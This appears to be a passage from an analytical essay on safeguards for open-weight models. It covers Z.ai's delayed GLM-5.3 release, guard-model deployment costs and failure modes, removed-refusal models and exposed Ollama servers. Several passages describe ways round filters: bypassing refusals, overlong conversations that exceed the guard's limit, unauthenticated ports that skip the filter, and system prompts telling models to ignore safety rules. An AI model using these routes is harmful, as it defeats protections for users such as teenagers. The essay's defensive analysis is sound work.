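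Later tests give some indirect evidence. Before the delay, Z.ai announced a score of 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, or about 8.7 of the test's 16 points. CAISI's score in September was slightly higher. The test setups differed, but the scores give no indication that Z.ai weakened the model's ability to build exploits before releasing it. If the company improved refusals instead, they were still easy to bypass in the tests by Fasano and colleagues.

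According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modify or use the public weights. Its plan to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to approved users could therefore work only on its own service.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that the delay shows Chinese practices for managing open-weight risks "are becoming more sophisticated". That seems right about the process, since a developer that tests before release can still decide not to publish. But it's hard to say how much the delay improved safety without knowing what Z.ai tested or what result would have stopped the release.

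A delay can also give defenders time to repair software. Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, and it announced a programme to scan open-source projects for bugs. Once installed, a fix keeps working even if an attacker alters the model's weights. But two weeks is very little time for maintainers to write each fix and for users to install it.

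*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of security exploits. It suggests that alarm about open models may exceed the threat, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. That argument is weaker now that GLM-5.3 has reached that outcome on eight of the tasks in the Japanese AI Safety Institute's test.

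The delay doesn't seem to have become a general rule even at Z.ai. A day before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported that the company had released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, together with its weights. People had already been using that model under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it. The model's MIT licence sets no safety conditions.

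The full GLM-5.3 has a stricter licence. noze's *GLM-5.3* explains that if a company sells access to the model and, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The rule doesn't apply to products that use the model for specific features, or to services that only pass requests to another host. A cloud company as large as Microsoft would need a review to host GLM-5.3, but a small company could host the same weights without a review or a filter.

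## What must someone who deploys the weights rebuild, and whom does that protect?

A small company that hosts GLM-5.3 or V4-Pro, perhaps to run a homework helper for teenagers, has to decide for itself what safeguards to put around the model. DeepSeek advised such deployers to build a filter like its own, but that advice doesn't cover all the decisions the company faces. Most of these decisions add expense or delay, or cause the filter to block harmless questions.

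### Making every message pass through the filter

Many people run open models with Ollama, a free program that loads a model and accepts requests from other software through a network port. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that Ollama has no built-in authentication. A direct installation accepts requests only from the same machine, but the standard setup for Docker, a tool for packaging software, opens the port to the network. Without a firewall, anyone who finds the port can send requests directly to the model, bypassing any filter in the company's own chat program. The company can prevent this with almost no effort by closing the port.

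### The policy and the prompt check

The company next needs rules. Qwen3Guard comes with Alibaba's categories, so the company doesn't have to write any. If it uses gpt-oss-safeguard, it writes its own policy, which the guard model rereads with every message, adding a little delay and cost. The company could start from DeepSeek's eleven standards, but the fifth would get in the way of a pupil writing an essay on cults. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, compares open guard tools by licence, size, language and type of output, which could help the company narrow its choice.

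A prompt check delays the first word of every answer. The company can hide most of the delay by letting the chatbot start writing while the guard model reads the prompt, and showing nothing until the check is done. If the guard model blocks the prompt, the company has paid for some text that nobody sees.

The check also needs hardware. vLLM is a popular program for serving models, and its setup guide *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* shows how to run the 8-billion-parameter guard on a single GPU. Without a GPU, guard models of 1 to 9 billion parameters take seconds per check, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). A company that already rents several GPUs for V4-Pro can add another at small expense, but someone with a laptop might skip the guard to avoid waiting several seconds before every answer.

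The company could also rent a guard model. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page lists an average price of about 5 cents per million tokens read and 30 cents per million written. If each check reads 1,500 tokens, including the policy, and writes 200 tokens of reasoning, a million checks cost about $140. That is cheap, but the company would be sending teenagers' conversations to another business, and it may have chosen to run its own model for privacy.

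### The answer check

The simplest way to check an answer is to wait until the chatbot has finished writing it. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to write, and the pupil sees nothing until the guard has checked it. Checking the answer as it streams lets the pupil see text immediately, but the guard may detect harmful text only after the pupil has seen some of it.

As a compromise, the company could always keep the newest 128 tokens off the screen, which would make pupils wait less than three seconds longer. In the Qwen Team's test on reasoning text, Qwen3Guard-Stream found the harmful content within 128 tokens about two-thirds of the time. In those cases, pupils would never see the harmful passage.

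Ready-made software can lose the benefit of streaming. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library gives developers one interface to different guard models. Its *Qwen3Guard-Stream* page describes a function that takes a finished answer, feeds it to the guard one token at a time and returns the worst verdict, so the pupil waits as long as with an ordinary guard. One mislabelled token is enough to fail the whole answer, whereas the Qwen Team required two in a row in its tests. To check answers as they are generated, the company would have to write the streaming code itself. It would also have to run code included with the guard's files and avoid version 5 of Transformers, the software that loads the model.

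### Doubtful cases

By default, any-guardrail blocks text that Qwen3Guard labels controversial. A developer can change this with one setting, but many probably won't. The library's *Qwen3Guard* page reports a false-alarm rate of 12.8 percent on XSTest and 81.4 percent on OR-Bench. Both tests use harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, so the rate for ordinary homework would be far lower. But teenagers study wars, drugs and poisons, and a strict setting would wrongly block schoolwork on those subjects most often.

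The company could let controversial text through, which would block fewer legitimate uses but miss more harm. It could send doubtful cases to a person, but a pupil who needs help with chemistry won't wait until tomorrow. Or it could have the chatbot answer again under more cautious instructions. This takes longer because the chatbot must generate a second answer, but the pupil still gets help, so it seems the best choice here.

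gpt-oss-safeguard needs a different approach because it gives a verdict without a score, as the library's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page notes. The company can't pick out doubtful cases with a threshold. It would have to add a label such as "unclear" to its policy and describe when the guard should use it.

### When the guard fails

Guard models sometimes crash or return output the software can't read. A system that "fails closed" then blocks the message, while one that "fails open" lets it through. Any-guardrail fails closed when it can't find a verdict in the output of Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. The company still has to decide what happens when the guard's server is down or too slow.

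Suppose the guard is unavailable for 0.1 percent of a million requests. Failing closed blocks those 1,000 messages. If one message in a thousand is harmful, failing open lets about one harmful message reach the chatbot unchecked, and the chatbot may refuse it anyway. Failing open looks better on those numbers, provided that the guard's failures happen at random.

An attacker can cause some failures on purpose. vLLM lists a limit of 32,768 tokens for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, while DeepSeek's model card for V4 (2026) gives a limit of 1 million for the chatbot. A user could therefore send a conversation about 30 times longer than the guard can process. The company should cap the length of conversations or check them in pieces, and block any message that is too long for the guard to check. The cap would block few users other than a pupil who pastes in a whole novel.

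### Logs and mistaken blocks

The company needs a record of each flagged message, the guard's verdict, the policy version and what the software did. Otherwise it can't tell a pupil why a question disappeared, or notice that one account has tried forty versions of the same request. But the record also holds teenagers' private questions, which someone could steal. Keeping only flagged conversations and deleting them after a month reduces that risk, but the company then can't search the unflagged ones for harmful answers that the guard missed.

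Somebody also has to read a sample of the flags. If most mistakes come from one rule, the company can rewrite it, raise the threshold or switch to a less strict mode. A button for disputing blocks would let pupils report many of the mistakes, though a few would also dispute correct blocks.

### A million requests

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A deployer receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The model refuses 70 percent of the harmful ones and answers the other 300. The guard model catches 85 percent of those harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 999,000 legitimate requests. The last column repeats the calculation with a guard that catches only half the harmful answers.

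| | Guard catches 85% | Guard catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers the model writes | 300 | 300 |
| Harmful answers the guard blocks | 255 | 150 |
| Harmful answers that reach users | 45 | 150 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The second column may be more accurate, because prompts that get past the model may also get past the guard. Developers usually measure a guard on all sorts of harmful text, including plain requests that almost any model would refuse. On this service, the guard has to catch the 300 requests that got past the model, and many of those will be disguised. In Young's test, Qwen3Guard missed most of the new harmful prompts, which were largely disguised.

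An answer check did better than this in DeepSeek's filter, where V3 reviewed its own answers to jailbreaks and the system withdrew about 94 percent of the harmful ones. A jailbreak can hide the purpose of a request, but the harmful content is often plain in the answer. The deployer can find out which result holds for its own guard by trying jailbreaks on its model and running the guard on the answers.

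The false alarms are the same in both columns. A pupil who sends 20 harmless messages a day would have one blocked about every five days. The first column has 10,245 flags in total, which would take a person about 85 hours to read at half a minute each. Reading a random 500 would take about four hours. Only a dozen of those would be correct, but the other 488 would show which rules cause the false alarms.

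A second, slower guard could reread only the flagged text. If it cleared 90 percent of the false alarms and kept 95 percent of the correct flags, false alarms would fall to 999, but harmful answers reaching users would rise from 45 to about 58. At the rented price above, the second reading would cost less than $2. Only users whose text the first guard flagged would wait longer.

The misses are much harder to find. In the first column, 45 harmful answers are spread among roughly 990,000 unflagged requests, or one in 22,000. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding a harmful answer. The deployer would do better to follow up complaints, or to run a different guard model over stored conversations when its servers have spare capacity.

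### Three people who download the same weights

How much any of this helps depends on who downloaded the model.

The homework company has users to protect, and they can't remove the filter. The filter can stop a pupil from getting advice on self-harm. It can also protect people outside the service, such as a stranger who would have received a pupil's phishing email. The company benefits too, since it has to answer to parents.

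A private user who runs a model to summarise letters or write code may reasonably do without a guard. It would take up memory, add delay and raise false alarms, and the user could switch it off if it blocked something they wanted. A guard could still help someone who wants a warning before reading disturbing material. A parent who lets a child use the model is in the same position as the homework company.

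The third person wants the harmful output, so they won't install a guard. Alibaba and OpenAI can publish guards, but that doesn't force anyone to use them. This person may not face the model's refusals either. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately weakened or removed the trained refusal, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Chinese models were the basis for 38 percent of all the repositories it identified. A tool released in late 2025 reduced the procedure to a single command, and production rose from about 89 new models a month to about 338.

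10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such models. It classed 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. These counts of published projects don't measure crimes or use, since a project may have thousands of users or none.

The third person can also use a computer that belongs to one of the other two. *Silent Brothers* (2026), a joint study by the security research team SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, warns that attackers can send work to unprotected Ollama servers while the owners pay for the electricity. A private user who opens the port by accident unknowingly becomes a host. A guard in their chat window wouldn't help, because the attacker's requests don't pass through it.

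### Do deployers install guards?

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a guard model, calls such models "a common safety layer for LLM deployments". Download counts give only mixed support for this. Ollama's model library shows how often people or their software have downloaded each model, and the figures used here are running totals from about May 2026. Hugging Face shows similar counts for models from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI, but each covers only about a month, with DeepSeek's from May 2026 and Qwen's from June.

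| Model | Type | Site | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, all sizes | Chatbot | Ollama | 85 million |
| Qwen3 | Chatbot | Ollama | 28.5 million |
| gpt-oss | Chatbot | Ollama | 9.5 million |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard | Ollama | 934,800 |
| ShieldGemma, from Google | Guard | Ollama | 864,300 |
| Granite Guardian 3, from IBM | Guard | Ollama | 314,000 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Guard | Ollama | 138,600 |
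| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Chatbot | Hugging Face | 2.59 million |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | Guard | Hugging Face | 1.33 million |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Guard | Hugging Face | 5,595 |

On Ollama, R1 has about 90 times as many downloads as Llama Guard 3. The four guard models together have about 2.25 million downloads, fewer than the 2.6 million for one version of Llama 2 with its refusals removed. On Hugging Face, by contrast, the smallest Qwen3Guard has half as many downloads as V4-Pro.

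Neither ratio shows what share of chatbots have a guard. A company may download a guard once and use it on a billion messages, or download it again every time a server restarts. Researchers also download guards to test them, and developers use them to train other models, as the Qwen Team did. A company could also rent a guard or write its own review prompt for a general model, and neither would count as a guard download.

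Some of the Ollama downloads may not reflect a person's choice. Samantha-Mistral, an obscure companion chatbot that nobody has updated for two years, has 930,500 downloads, almost as many as Llama Guard 3's 934,800. Dozens of other old models have between 800,000 and a million. Automated programs copying the whole library many times could explain these similar counts. If so, the number of people who deliberately chose Llama Guard 3 could be far smaller than its download count. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models, uses downloads as its main measure of adoption but adds a measure of which models people use, because downloads alone don't show that.

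Internet scans by SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days, all reachable by strangers. Nearly half listed their models as able to use tools, for example to run code or call other software. At least 201 servers had a standard system prompt with instructions to ignore the model's safety rules. That is about one in 870, but the count includes only prompts that the servers exposed.

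Xu and colleagues scanned every day for a year and found 152,137 addresses, but only 16,059 on the last day. Over a quarter of the addresses appeared on a single day. The larger totals are therefore roughly ten times the number of servers open at any one time, and a server that changes its address may be counted twice. No guard model was among the ten most common models, and the second most common was a small distilled version of R1.

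These scans don't show that deployers rarely use guards. They find only servers that somebody left open, and a company careful enough to install a filter is probably also careful enough to close the port. The scans also miss filters that run in other software. They do provide some evidence about careless owners. Xu and colleagues looked at five known security flaws in Ollama and found that between 0.43 and 2.90 percent of the affected addresses had a fixed version installed by the end of the study. Owners who don't install a free security update are unlikely to read a sample of false alarms every week.

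A survey of deployers would be better evidence than downloads or scans, but published reviews have tended to look at developers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), for instance, examined the technical reports and model cards of widely downloaded models to see which safeguards their developers describe. Those documents can show what safeguards a developer offered but not what deployers installed.

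### Who is responsible for the missing filter?

One view is that safety is a property of the deployed system, so a developer has done enough if it releases the model with a guard or good advice. DeepSeek comes closest to this position. After R1 got poor results without a filter, DeepSeek recommended that deployers build one. Its model card for V4 contains no advice about filters for people who download the weights. They get only the MIT licence, while API customers have to follow DeepSeek's terms of service.

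OpenAI accepts part of this view. It lets developers decide "how, if at all," to use gpt-oss-safeguard's classifications. But it also describes its approach as defence in depth, with trained refusal and classifiers as separate layers, so it doesn't treat classifiers as a substitute for training.

The argument for leaving safety to deployers is that they know things about their users that the developer can't. The homework company knows its users are teenagers, and a security company knows its staff need working exploits. If the developer trained one strict standard into the weights, the model would fail many legitimate users, and some of them would switch to a copy with the refusals removed.

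On the other view, a developer must assume the filter will be missing. CAISI tests Chinese weights without a filter and treats even those results as a lower bound. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar assumption when they remove dangerous material from the training data. China's 2025 standard applies a mild version of this idea to hosted services through its requirement for unfiltered output.

SentinelLABS calls the underlying problem a "governance inversion", in which responsibility is spread over thousands of homes and small servers while nearly all of them depend on models from a few laboratories. It calls for laboratories and others to monitor what happens after a release and to coordinate when people misuse a model, but it doesn't conclude that laboratories should stop releasing weights.

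The two sides are mostly talking about different downloaders. The first view works well for the homework company, which has the knowledge and the motive to install a filter. It fails for a downloader who wants the harmful output, because once the developer has released the weights, nobody is both willing and able to stop that person. How much this matters depends on what the model can do without a filter. A guard and some advice may be enough for a model whose worst output is an insulting poem or a clumsy phishing email, but they are not enough for one like GLM-5.3, which can build working exploits.

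The first view also assumes that deployers follow advice, and open Ollama servers suggest that many don't. Changing the defaults would probably work better. Xu and colleagues found that ten cloud and hosting companies account for 47 percent of their observations, and propose that those companies warn customers about open servers and that safer settings be the default. Ollama and the cloud companies could likewise install a guard with every chatbot unless the customer declines, much as Microsoft already does with its filter on Azure. This would reach deployers who never thought about filtering, though private users who don't turn the guard off would use some extra memory and get false alarms.
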